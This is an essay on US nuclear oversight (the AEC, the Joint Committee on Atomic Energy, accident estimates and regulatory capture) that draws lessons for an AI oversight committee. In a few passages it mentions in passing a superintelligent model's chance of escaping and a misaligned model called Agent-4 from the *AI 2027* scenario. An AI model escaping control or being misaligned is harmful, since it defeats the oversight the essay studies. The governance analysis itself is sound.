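A safety feature caused the accident. Cone-shaped guides sat below the core to spread out molten fuel in a meltdown, and thin zirconium liners protected the guides from the heat. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, two of the six liners came loose, and the liquid sodium coolant carried them up against the bottom of the core. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof* reports that the liners cut off about 97% of the coolant to two fuel assemblies. Nearly 40% of one assembly and about 25% of the other melted.

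The operators shut the reactor down by hand. Michigan News Source, citing federal regulators, reports that nobody was hurt and no elevated radiation escaped. Repairs took almost four years, partly because of a sodium explosion in May 1970. The reactor closed for good after an attempt to extend its operating licence failed in August 1972, according to Nave's *Fermi I Breeder Reactor*.

In the AEC's defense, the public came to no harm. But its safety advisers had said that too little was known about this kind of reactor, and a part meant to limit a meltdown then caused one. A single accident cannot settle whether the 1956 permit was a reasonable risk. The AEC's handling of the decision is easier to fault, because it withheld its advisers' doubts from the governor of the state where it let the company build.

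### Accident estimates

Congress wanted to know how bad an accident could be before it agreed to insure the nuclear industry. In 1957, the Atomic Energy Commission published *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually known as WASH-740. In it, researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that the worst accident at a typical reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat could cause up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. The insurance available under the Price-Anderson Act would have paid for about 8% of the damage.

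The AEC stressed that such an accident was extremely unlikely. It put the chance at around one in a million per reactor per year, but acknowledged that nobody knew the true figure. Unlike the damage estimate, which was calculated, this probability was based largely on a poll of expert opinion.

In 1964 the JCAE asked for an update. The results were worse, mainly because newer reactors were bigger and held more radioactive material. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives the new estimates as 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion in damage.

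Wellock (2021) explains in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that the AEC hoped a proper estimate of the probability of a major accident would put these numbers in context. From the little operating experience available, one contractor could show only that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation. If the true rate were that high, a country with 1,000 reactors would have two major accidents a year. A second method, which relied more on judgement, produced rates between one accident in 100 million years and one in 10 quadrillion. The AEC's regulatory staff considered both estimates useless.

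The AEC turned down requests for the updated study from anti-nuclear campaigners and Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska, and released it only in 1973, when a lawyer threatened to sue. The AEC had a reasonable argument for caution, since worst-case figures without a reliable probability can mislead people. But it had published the reassuring one-in-a-million figure, which rested on no better evidence.

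By then the AEC had hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the odds of an accident by tracing how thousands of reactor parts could fail. The AEC's general manager hoped the study would "bury WASH-740". James Ramey, a powerful commissioner, resisted any estimate of casualties, saying, "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it." He gave way in May 1973, after Rasmussen offered a rough early estimate that matched the familiar figure of one in a million.

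Rasmussen's draft of August 1974 estimated the overall probability of an accident at one in 17,000, nearly 60 times higher than the AEC's own experts had estimated, though it found that the consequences would usually be limited. Small leaks and human mistakes contributed more to the danger than the spectacular failures that had preoccupied regulators. The AEC had commissioned the study largely to win over the public, but the results showed that its experts had been too confident.

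A joint AI committee might rely on the same sort of number. If every specialist it consulted put a model's chance of escaping at one in a million, their agreement could reflect a shared assumption rather than evidence. Rasmussen could study pumps and valves that had failed many times before, but nobody has a comparable record for superintelligent models.

### The emergency-cooling hearings

Early reactors had a strong containment building as a last line of defence. By the late 1960s companies were ordering reactors so large that a melted core might break through the containment. Safety then depended on emergency cooling systems, which flood the core with water if a pipe breaks. The AEC's advisers and regulatory staff wanted more tests of these systems, but the agency diverted money from that research to its breeder programme.

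In tests in Idaho in late 1970 and early 1971, researchers heated a model reactor core, let the cooling water escape through a break, and injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept the emergency water out of the core, and about 90% of it ran out through the same break. The AEC's methods had not predicted this. The tests did not prove that the emergency systems would fail in a real reactor, because the model was very different, with a core nine inches long instead of twelve feet.

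The AEC tried to keep the results quiet, and for a time withheld them even from the JCAE. Utilities were complaining about slow licensing, and the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, was asking President Nixon to support the breeder reactor. News of the tests could have slowed licensing further and hurt Seaborg's request. In June 1971 the AEC issued interim cooling rules before its own task force had finished studying the problem.

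When the tests became known, the Union of Concerned Scientists attacked the interim rules, and scientists in the AEC's own laboratories shared some of its doubts. The AEC agreed to public hearings, which began in early 1972, took 135 days over a year and a half, and filled more than 22,000 pages. Opponents accused the AEC of stifling a staff witness who disagreed with its position. The final rules made only small changes to the interim ones, though Walker and Wellock consider them important.

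The hearings were slow and bad-tempered, but they revealed disagreements among the agency's experts that its leaders had been reluctant to publicize. A joint committee that heard the same experts in private could overstate how much they agreed.

### The split of 1974

James Schlesinger, who became chairman in 1971, tried to reform the AEC without breaking it up. He told an industry meeting that the agency would no longer fight the industry's political battles and would act mainly as "a referee serving the public interest". Environmentalists liked the speech, but many of the old disputes continued, and critics kept comparing the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse.

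President Nixon wanted a separate licensing agency for nearly the opposite reason. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, he hoped it would approve reactors faster. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974, with support from both those who wanted more caution and those who wanted more speed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety and licensing. Research and development went to the Energy Research and Development Administration, which later became part of the Department of Energy, as POWER's *Too Dumb to Meter, Part 3* notes.

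Because the NRC did not also have to promote nuclear power, it was much freer than the AEC to admit mistakes. The executive summary in the final version of Rasmussen's study compared nuclear accidents favourably with plane crashes and other hazards, which Ramey had wanted for its publicity value. Critics objected that the accident estimates were far too uncertain to support the comparison, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the summary.

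Two months later, about half of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Similar malfunctions had happened at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together. Dividing the AEC had given the regulator fewer reasons to ignore warnings, but the regulator still needed a way to notice them. The NRC did not set up an office to review operating data until after the accident.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

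The AEC's commissioners were public officials, and no company had a vote. They still approved a reactor that their safety advisers doubted, and the agency repeatedly withheld inconvenient findings. Taking away the executives' votes would therefore not be enough to make an AI committee a careful regulator. If the officials' main task were to beat China, they could convince themselves to take risks even if the developer had no influence over them.

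The AEC was also in a much stronger position than those officials would be. It owned the fuel, which companies had to borrow to run a reactor. It had secret data, its own laboratories and close to a monopoly of expertise, even though contractors employed most of the workers. AI developers, by contrast, own their models and employ most of the people who understand them. If officials doubted what a developer told them about its model, their best source of a second opinion might be another developer. In 1957, the JCAE's staff thought there were too few nuclear experts to fill a separate regulator. A government hiring AI experts would have to compete with some of the richest companies in the world.

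AI should be easier to regulate than nuclear power was in one respect. The AEC had to persuade utilities to build reactors and feared that strict rules would drive them away. AI developers need little encouragement, so a government could be strict without killing the industry. It would lose much of that freedom if it relied on a single company to keep the country's lead, as the President does in *AI 2027*.

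An AI committee would also have less time to correct its mistakes. Congress needed a year to make the AEC publish its advisers' reports, and the courts took almost five years to settle the dispute over the Fermi permit. Those delays were tolerable because the company was still building the reactor. Similar delays would be too long during an intelligence explosion, so any right to see the safety staff's reports or challenge the committee would have to exist before its first vote.

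## The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy as overseer and partner

Congress oversaw the AEC through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (JCAE). The committee was "joint" only in that its members came from both the House and the Senate, and neither the AEC nor any company had a seat. The JCAE is still relevant to AI because over thirty years it went from checking the AEC's decisions to helping make them.

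### The committee's powers

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the JCAE along with the AEC. Many legislators were uneasy about giving the AEC's five commissioners so much power, and a strong committee offered some reassurance. The Congressional Research Service relays a suggestion that the drafters had in mind a wartime arrangement in which the chairmen of four congressional committees approved money for the bomb project, hidden in other agencies' budgets, while most of Congress knew nothing about it.

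The JCAE had 18 members, nine from each chamber, and no more than five of each nine could belong to the same party. A party that controlled both chambers could therefore hold at most ten seats, and one defection in an otherwise party-line vote would produce a 9–9 tie. The fictional committee in *AI 2027* has no such limit on party membership.

Every bill that was mainly about atomic energy went to the JCAE, and only the appropriations committees could compete with it. No other permanent joint committee in modern times has had the power to send bills to the floor. The JCAE gave both chambers the same text, and if they passed different versions, its members negotiated the compromise.

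The Act also required the AEC to keep the JCAE "fully and currently informed". The word "currently" was especially valuable because it let members hear about decisions while the AEC was still making them. In 1954 Congress extended the duty to the Defense Department's atomic work and told all other agencies to answer the JCAE's requests for information. The JCAE could classify information that originated within the committee, which helped it keep that information from other committees.

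About twenty people worked for the JCAE at any one time, while a 1946 law limited most other committees to four professional staff and six clerks. The JCAE set its employees' pay and could borrow experts from government agencies.

From 1951, the AEC had to submit some proposals to the JCAE and wait thirty days while Congress was in session before acting on them. The first rule covered plans to share restricted atomic data with other countries. Congress later added long-term electricity contracts, certain payments to contractors and decisions about what to keep secret. The delay gave the JCAE a chance to block a plan, though the threat of blocking it was usually enough to get the AEC to negotiate.

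Congress could not give a committee this blocking power today. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto, which let one or both chambers cancel an executive decision without sending the President a bill to sign or veto. Congress could still give a committee the JCAE's other powers. It could require thirty days' notice of a plan, but to stop the plan, both chambers would have to pass a law, probably over the President's veto. The Congressional Research Service notes that they could also apply pressure through the reports that accompany spending bills.

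### The hydrogen bomb decision

The JCAE was fairly passive for its first three years but became much more assertive after 23 September 1949, when President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. The following week, AEC chairman David Lilienthal told the JCAE that the right response was to speed up the existing weapons programme. Senator Brien McMahon, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the JCAE, thought this was far too little. His staff director, William Borden, wanted a hydrogen bomb and a nuclear-powered aircraft to carry it.

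An ordinary atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy atoms such as uranium. In a hydrogen bomb, which officials called the "Super", an atomic explosion would heat forms of hydrogen until their nuclei fused and released much more energy. Designers could make the bomb more powerful by adding cheap fuel. In 1949 nobody knew whether such a bomb would work.

The bomb's supporters reached the JCAE quickly, according to Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, an official history of the AEC. The Berkeley physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez had lunch with McMahon on 10 October. Later that month, three JCAE members visited the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, where they heard from Edward Teller, the scientist most eager to build the Super.

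The AEC's scientific advisers met at the end of October and reached the opposite view. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but all eight members present opposed an all-out effort. The bomb would probably need tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen that the AEC would have to make in reactors, and only tests could show whether a design worked. The bomb would also be too powerful to use only against military targets.

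Six of the advisers wanted the United States to renounce the Super unconditionally. They wrote that it might become "a weapon of genocide" and that the existing stock of atomic bombs would be enough to answer a Soviet attack. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, condemned the weapon just as strongly but wanted to invite other countries to renounce it too. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by any country that broke such a pledge.

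The five AEC commissioners could not agree. On 9 November Lilienthal (1949) sent Truman a memorandum setting out their views. The State Department later printed it in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs, Foreign Economic Policy*. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth recommended against developing the Super "at this time". Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to hold secret arms control talks with the Soviet Union first, then develop the bomb if the talks failed and the Pentagon agreed.

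The memorandum also explained why Truman had to decide soon. Members of the JCAE had returned from their tour eager for a programme at the highest priority, and McMahon planned to call a special meeting within weeks. The committee was therefore already setting the timetable before a policy existed.

McMahon answered the advisers in a letter of about 5,000 words, *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*. He accused them of contradicting themselves. If the Super could do no more than existing bombs, he argued, there was no reason to single it out, and if it was far more destructive, it would surely be decisive in war. By his figures, about 143 atomic bombs would match one Super that destroyed 1,000 square miles. He saw no moral difference between one huge explosion and many smaller ones that did equal damage. He warned that "if we let Russia get the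 super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain".

The advisers had not really contradicted themselves, because a weapon can kill far more civilians without doing much more to win a war, especially if few targets are large enough to need it. McMahon knew of only two or three Soviet cities that large, although he named other possible targets, such as fleets and groups of air bases. His warning about the Soviet Union was harder to dismiss. The advisers had doubted that the Soviets would necessarily have a Super within a decade, but the Soviets tested one within six years. Still, neither side had good evidence on whether American restraint in 1949 would have made Soviet restraint more likely.

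In January 1950 the JCAE discussed the Super in closed sessions, and McMahon read the advisers' report aloud to his colleagues. On 20 January General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, explained why the military chiefs disagreed with the report, drawing on a critique they had just finished. Lilienthal wanted to send the critique to the advisers so that they could respond. Truman considered the critique confidential advice, so the scientists who had written the report could not read the objections the JCAE had heard.

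A week later the commissioners testified, and committee members pressed them to say how they had voted in November. Pike eventually disclosed that three of the five had opposed all-out development, but neither he nor Smyth would give his current view. Hewlett and Duncan conclude that the JCAE "had carried the day".

Truman, however, made the final decision before the JCAE had finished its recommendation. The committee met on 30 January to draft it, ran out of time, and planned to finish the next afternoon. Just after 12:30 p.m. on 31 January, Truman met Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson, and decided within about ten minutes to go ahead. In his public announcement, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) said only that the AEC would "continue its work" on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. He directed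 the AEC to find out whether the bomb was feasible, at a pace it would agree with the Defense Department.

It is hard to say how much of this the JCAE caused. The military chiefs wanted the bomb anyway, and the State Department had come to support testing its feasibility. Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, believed that his memorandum to the other commissioners had started the debate. The JCAE's clearest effect was to make the decision hard to delay. On the last morning, Lilienthal asked for a review of the country's reliance on weapons of mass destruction before any decision on the Super. Acheson found little to disagree with, but said the pressure from Congress was too great to postpone the decision.

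Truman told Lilienthal that a quiet review would have been possible if Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado, a member of the JCAE, had not talked about the bomb on television in November. Johnson had revealed the secret while criticising scientists for leaking secrets.

The special committee of Acheson, Johnson and Lilienthal also recommended a broader study of national strategy, but it left the AEC's chairman out of the group that would conduct it. The AEC knew more about the weapons than any other agency, but Acheson wanted its chairman left out partly because the JCAE's legal right to information would require the AEC to tell it about the study.

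### Shared decisions and secret information

During the 1950s the JCAE became a partner in running the atomic programme. The AEC originally had permanent authority to operate, but from 1954 it needed a new law for each construction project, and from 1963 it needed one for all its activities. The JCAE wrote those laws and sometimes used them to start projects that the administration opposed. It also expected the final say when the AEC reorganised its staff.

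The arrangement gave the AEC a powerful ally. The JCAE defended its programmes against the House Appropriations Committee, and once won a compromise on the agency's budget by keeping the Senate in session until dawn. The AEC and the JCAE settled many of their disagreements before anyone introduced a bill, so those disagreements never reached the public.

Craig Hosmer, a California Republican on the JCAE and a former AEC lawyer, was uncomfortable with this. In 1960 he complained that there was only "a shadowy and blurred understanding" of which policy decisions belonged to the JCAE and which to the AEC, and that it was sometimes unclear what counted as policy. He wanted a law to settle the matter. Without one, each body could blame the other for a bad decision, and the JCAE would often have to investigate projects it had helped to start.

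Other legislators could have asked harder questions, but they lacked the facts. Senator Stuart Symington of Missouri had been the first Secretary of the Air Force and had then served eighteen years on the Senate Armed Services Committee, yet he still did not know how many atomic weapons the military had or where it kept them. When the military refused to tell his Foreign Relations subcommittee which weapons were overseas, he sought a seat on the JCAE, which he joined in 1971. He got the information, but the JCAE's closeness to the AEC and the Pentagon shocked him. The influence of Vice Admiral Hyman Rickover, whose nuclear-powered ships and submarines cost billions of dollars, particularly disturbed him.

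Some of these secrets were worth protecting, and a committee of 18 is less likely to leak than a Congress of more than 500. But the secrecy meant that only people who belonged to the JCAE or worked with it could tell whether it was overseeing the programme well. When the committee was united, Congress almost always followed its lead, even when the administration strongly objected.

The partnership was not always friendly. Strauss, who had been McMahon's ally over the hydrogen bomb, became chairman of the AEC in 1953 and also advised President Eisenhower on atomic energy. He withheld some information from the JCAE, arguing that he could not give the President confidential advice if he had to report it to Congress. This angered Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the JCAE in 1955 and 1956 and thought Congress should take part in the work of executive agencies. The two men already disliked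 each other, having quarrelled over public electricity supplies and Strauss's refusal to defend Oppenheimer against accusations of disloyalty. Relations worsened when the AEC kept its advisers' doubts about the Fermi reactor secret.

Strauss turned down another term in 1958. The JCAE made his successor, John McCone, promise to run the AEC the way it wanted before it would confirm him, and McCone later opposed the President's budget policies. The JCAE had won, but only after Strauss had held out for years. Its legal right to information was much less useful while the head of the agency was determined to resist it. The AEC resisted again in 1971, when it temporarily withheld the results of the emergency-cooling tests.

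The JCAE was also weaker when its members disagreed. In 1973 a new AEC chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, reorganised the agency's staff without asking permission. Some members were annoyed and others admired her for it, so the reorganisation stood.

### The nuclear industry and the end of the JCAE

By the 1970s critics were accusing the JCAE of working for the nuclear industry. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called it a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". *Too Dumb to Meter*, a hostile history serialised in POWER, describes an "iron triangle" of the AEC, the industry and Congress, with the JCAE as its strongest side. Companies lobbied the JCAE when the AEC did not give them what they wanted. James Ramey moved from the AEC to the JCAE's top staff job in 1956. President Kennedy nominated him to the AEC in 1962, and as a commissioner he later resisted estimates of reactor casualties. Chet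 Holifield, who chaired the JCAE several times, became a lobbyist for General Electric after leaving Congress.

These connections show that the JCAE was close to the industry, but not that the industry controlled it. In 1956 Holifield co-sponsored a bill that would have made the government build reactors itself, and private electricity companies opposed it. Anderson forced the AEC to publish its safety advisers' reports. Members had been enthusiastic about atomic energy since the 1940s, before there were commercial reactors to lobby for, and when they criticised the AEC, they usually wanted it to move faster. This suggests that the members' convictions, as well as lobbying, made them poor critics of nuclear power. A rule against taking industry jobs would have restricted Holifield's later career without changing what he believed as chairman.

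The JCAE lost its unity as the public grew more worried about reactor safety, radioactive waste and the spread of nuclear weapons. Some members wanted to turn it into a general energy committee. In 1974, the year Congress abolished the AEC, the House gave its Interior Committee oversight of civilian nuclear power. Many liberal Democrats hoped to slow nuclear development and saw the JCAE as an obstacle.

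Congress voted to abolish the JCAE in August 1977, but U.S. Congress' *Public Law 95-110* (1977) preserved the duty to keep legislators "fully and currently informed". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the new Department of Energy now had to inform whichever ordinary committees covered their work, which ended the JCAE's near-monopoly on the information. The Defense and State Departments had a similar duty on nuclear security.

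### The 9/11 Commission's recommendation

Interest in the JCAE revived in 2004. In July, the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional" and proposed either a joint intelligence committee modelled on the JCAE or a single committee in each chamber with power over both policy and spending. A spokesman for the commission said of the JCAE in Roll Call's *Panel That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again*, "It had a lot of prestige. It had a lot of power." The Senate's historian, Richard Baker, agreed that it had had the staff and authority it needed.

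The proposal had a good case behind it. When several committees share oversight, each legislator may see only part of a problem and has little time to learn a technical subject. The JCAE kept the same people responsible for years. Few members left, because they could serve without giving up another committee seat, and Holifield and Melvin Price stayed from 1946 until the 1970s. Officials also had a single committee to share secrets with and answer to.

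But a senior Republican aide in the Senate told Roll Call that a joint committee would "weaken oversight, not strengthen it". The aide also said that nobody wanted to serve on one. According to the same article, each chamber had spent the previous few decades trying to take back the authority it once gave to joint committees. The new committee would also have concentrated power in a small group whose members might come to think alike.

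The 9/11 Commission found the two existing intelligence committees too weak, even though they were entitled to full and current information in the exact words of the 1946 Act. That wording therefore cannot have been the main source of the JCAE's strength. Presidents often let the JCAE have its way, and most other legislators knew little about atomic energy and deferred to it. It also never had to operate while different parties controlled the House and Senate.

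Congress did not take up the idea. The Senate reorganised its oversight committees in October 2004 without creating a joint one, and the intelligence bills that the two chambers passed that month did not include one either.

### What could carry over to AI

The JCAE's right to information is the feature most worth copying. In *AI 2027*, Congress learns from a newspaper that Agent-4 may be misaligned. A committee with the JCAE's rights could have heard about the safety team's memo in September, before the White House set up the Oversight Committee. However, the duty to inform the JCAE applied to government agencies, which owned most of the technology. AI developers own their models, so a new law would have to impose the duty on the companies as well. Otherwise, officials could keep information from Congress by not asking the developer for it, much as Acheson kept the AEC out of the strategy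 study.

An AI committee would also need staff who understood the models well enough to notice what a developer had left out. A staff of twenty would be small compared with a developer's workforce, but it could read test results and interview safety researchers. Setting its own salaries would help the committee recruit, since AI companies pay far more than Congress normally does. A waiting period before staff could move to a developer would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but it would also deter some of the best candidates.

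Continuity would be useful only if it began early. McMahon had four years to learn about atomic weapons before the Soviet test, and Joint Committee members could spend months touring laboratories and holding hearings. An intelligence explosion might be over in that time, so the members and staff of an AI oversight committee would need security clearances and a working knowledge of AI before the first serious warning.

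Several of the JCAE's advantages would be hard to recreate. AI affects jobs, schools, courts and electricity bills as well as defence, so few legislators would leave the whole subject to one committee. They would be right, because a committee that alone knew what was happening could mislead the rest of Congress as easily as inform it. The thirty-day rule would also do little good if the developer kept working during the wait. At Agent-4's pace, thirty days would bring more than four years of ordinary progress. For the rule to work, the developer would have to leave the disputed model switched off until Congress had responded.

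The JCAE's record also shows that a well-informed committee is not necessarily cautious. Its members read the scientists' warnings about the hydrogen bomb but pushed ahead because they feared the Soviet Union more. An AI committee might well do the same. If its members had the right to see decisions in advance but no role in approving them, they could at least avoid defending their own past approvals. Other committees would need enough access to the same evidence to challenge its members.

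## Regulatory capture and the case for giving developers seats

No company had a vote on the Atomic Energy Commission or the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, yet both grew closer to the nuclear industry than their critics thought healthy. A joint oversight committee would give the developer votes from the start. Opponents could call this capture by design, and supporters could answer that officials can't oversee a project they don't understand. People often use "capture" for any decision that pleases a company, so the two sides would need to define the term before they could settle the disagreement.

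Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define regulatory capture as a process, or its result, in which an industry deliberately and repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. This can happen when a legislature writes a law or when an agency applies it, and other interests, such as labour unions, could do the same. In "corrosive capture", companies get an agency to loosen its rules or stop enforcing them. The book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter's *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, suggests that this is now probably more common than the older practice of using rules to shut out competitors.

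### How industries get their way

The best-known theory of capture is about that older practice. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. One of his examples was the American quota on oil imports, which cost the country at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, although the oil industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash.

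Spread over some 200 million Americans, $5 billion came to about $25 each. Few people would study import policy to save $25, and fewer would change their vote over it. The oil companies had billions at stake, so lobbying and funding campaigns were worth the money. A politician who opposed them would make rich enemies and get little thanks from consumers. Stigler expected this pattern wherever a policy brought large benefits to a few and small costs to many.

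He also explained that the industry wanted a quota rather than cash because existing refiners would have had to share a subsidy with every new entrant, whereas a quota protected them. He predicted that any industry with enough political power will try to control the entry of rivals. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

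A vote on an AI model could be just as lopsided. The developer might gain billions from keeping its best model running, while the added risk would fall on everyone. Unlike the $25, the harm to each person could be enormous, but most people wouldn't know that anyone had made the decision. Stigler's theory also fits the transfer of competitors' computing power to OpenBrain in *AI 2027*. The President's reason is the race with China, but the transfer also leaves OpenBrain, the leading company, with fewer rivals.

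An industry can also get its way because officials depend on it for information. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast, companies know far more than regulators do, and a few companies control most of the resources. Officials who recognise the gaps in their knowledge ask experts, many of whom work for companies with a stake in the answer. Without lying, a developer can influence officials by choosing which tests to run and which results to put on the first page. It can also send so much technical material that only well-funded participants can keep up, which the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls "information capture".

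This kind of dependence is hard to judge. Moss and Carpenter describe work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty, who found that in a complicated field, decisions may favour the industry even when the regulator is doing its best for the public, because the regulator can get the facts only from the industry. The public may still be better off than it would be with a ban or with no regulation at all.

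Officials may also come to see things as the industry does, which James Kwak, another legal scholar, calls cultural capture. The official sincerely believes that helping the industry is good for the public, and has not been bribed or deceived. The idea is old. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the law regulating railroads. Olney wrote that the older the railroads' regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission, got, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things".

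A joint committee would be prone to this kind of capture. Its members would share secrets they could discuss with almost nobody else, meet the same few people every week, and worry about the same foreign rival. The executives would also have great prestige, and an official might hesitate to ask one of them a basic question. Kwak suggests employing independent "devil's advocates" inside agencies. An AI committee could give someone the job of arguing for suspension at every meeting, so that officials wouldn't have to raise the awkward objections themselves. The job would need to go to someone who didn't hope to work for the developer later.

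### How to prove capture

Carpenter and Moss think that people diagnose capture far too readily. In their view, anyone who alleges it should do all of the following:

- give an account of the public interest that critics could, in principle, show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry intended the move and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

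The public interest is the hardest of these to identify. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter suggests looking for it in statutes that Congress has passed, the President has signed and the courts have upheld. An investigator could then compare an agency's actions with what the law required.

A plausible accusation of capture can fail when the record is examined. In 1927, the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, which protected existing stations from competition. Many scholars came to regard this as a classic case of capture, but David Moss and Jonathan Decker examined the record and found no evidence that the stations had exerted improper influence. The stations had little need to, because every major interest group, including listeners and manufacturers, supported the decision. Olney's letter is weak evidence for a similar reason, since it shows what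 one railroad lawyer expected of the Interstate Commerce Commission rather than what the commission did.

The test also helps to distinguish capture from similar things. Bribery is a crime even if the official takes the money and changes nothing, and most capture in the United States probably involves no bribes. Companies can instead influence officials through campaign contributions, hopes of a future job or the threat of a lawsuit, much of which is legal. Honest persuasion is not capture either. If a developer gives officials sound evidence that a suspicious log entry came from a software fault, and they let the model keep running, their decision helps the company but is also correct. Cooperation, such as lending engineers to set up a secure test laboratory, is also harmless unless officials repay the favour with softer decisions.

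Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires intent, so it would miss one of the most likely ways for an AI committee to go wrong. Suppose an executive sincerely believes that a pause would hand the future to China, and persuades the officials to keep a misaligned model in use. The result could be a catastrophe, but it would not count as capture because the executive was not knowingly working against the public. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may miss some real cases.

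Capture also varies in degree, and Moss and Carpenter use an inequality to distinguish weak capture from strong. Let B be a regulation's benefits, K its costs, C the loss from capture, and η the smallest net benefit that would make the regulation worth having. Capture is weak when B − K − C is at least η and strong when it is less. Suppose a committee's decisions would be worth 100 to the public without capture, the committee costs 20 to run, and η is zero. If the loss from capture is 30, the public still gains 50 and should try to reform the committee. If the loss is 90, the public is 10 worse off than it would be with no committee.

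Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare. This is only slightly reassuring for a superintelligence project, where a single bad decision could make C larger than all the benefits combined. The inequality also compares a regulation only with having none. The realistic alternative to a joint committee may be a regulator run entirely by officials, and a joint committee could be better than no regulation but worse than that alternative.

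### How AI companies influence policy

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues studied industry influence on American AI policy by interviewing people who had observed it. Wei held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics and other researchers, and people from American, British and European think tanks and advocacy groups. None worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Wei showed them a table of possible methods of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

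Experts in 15 of the 17 interviews pointed to agenda-setting, which means influencing what policymakers discuss. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, the capture of academics in 10, and companies' management of the information policymakers receive in nine. Influence through the media and through the industry's high status came up in seven each. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence the companies had.

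The interviewees' fears were closer to corrosive capture than to Stigler's theory. Most worried about weak regulation or none, and few worried about strict rules that would keep out small competitors. One described attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising the computing power threshold at which a model counts as advanced. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly observes that large technology firms have often used existing rules to their advantage instead of seeking new barriers against competitors.

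These interviews are good evidence of what informed outsiders noticed in early 2024, but weaker evidence of how often companies used each method or whether it worked. The table may have prompted some of the answers, and people inside the companies might have described the same meetings differently. The interviewees also named 14 goals for AI regulation. Nearly all the interviewees wanted to prevent harm, but they agreed on little else, which makes it hard to say when a policy has moved away from the public interest.

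In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for capture in 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed AI rules and requests for information from ten federal agencies. They used language models to extract the sources that each comment cited. Comments from universities, civil-society groups, trade associations and government bodies cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as company comments of the same length. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as companies did. This is the opposite of what one would expect if companies were overwhelming regulators with technical material.

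Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for information capture through public comments alone, but add that the industry has an enormous advantage in lobbying, congressional testimony and the media. The result may therefore be weak evidence about a joint committee, whose members would get their information in private briefings that universities could not respond to. A more relevant exploratory finding is that when companies cited their own research, 64% of the citations were to work that had not been peer reviewed, compared with 39% for universities. Most of the research that reached a joint committee would be the developer's own, and few outsiders would have reviewed it.

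*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies' influence threatens the rule of law. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, the researchers found lobbying, retaliation against whistleblowers and lawmakers, large political donations, and former policymakers who went to work for AI companies. They also found that some public officials owned shares in companies that the government regulated. The researchers point to lessons from campaigns over tobacco, drugs and oil, including calls to separate public from private interests. A joint committee would do nearly the opposite, because it would give developers seats alongside government officials.

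Such a list is useful evidence of what companies do, but proving capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard would also require tracing a particular tactic to a particular change in policy. The motives of those who allege capture also warrant some caution. The forum post *reverse regulatory capture* uses its title to describe companies' habit of warning about capture to defeat regulation, and Wei and colleagues also doubt that all such warnings are sincere.

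### Can a company capture a board on which it votes?

At an ordinary agency, capture means that officials who should be independent have started to serve the industry. On a joint committee, some members openly represent the company, so it seems odd to call it capture when an executive votes for the company's interests.

The company could still capture the officials. If it won them over with job prospects or political help, the committee would lose the only members whose task was to represent the public. An investigator could look for this by comparing the officials' votes with the safety staff's advice. If the staff recommended twelve restrictions in a year and most of the officials sided with the company against ten of them, the pattern would be worrying, provided the staff's advice was a fair guide to the public interest. The investigator would still need to establish whether the company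 had caused it, because the officials might have opposed the restrictions out of their own fear of China.

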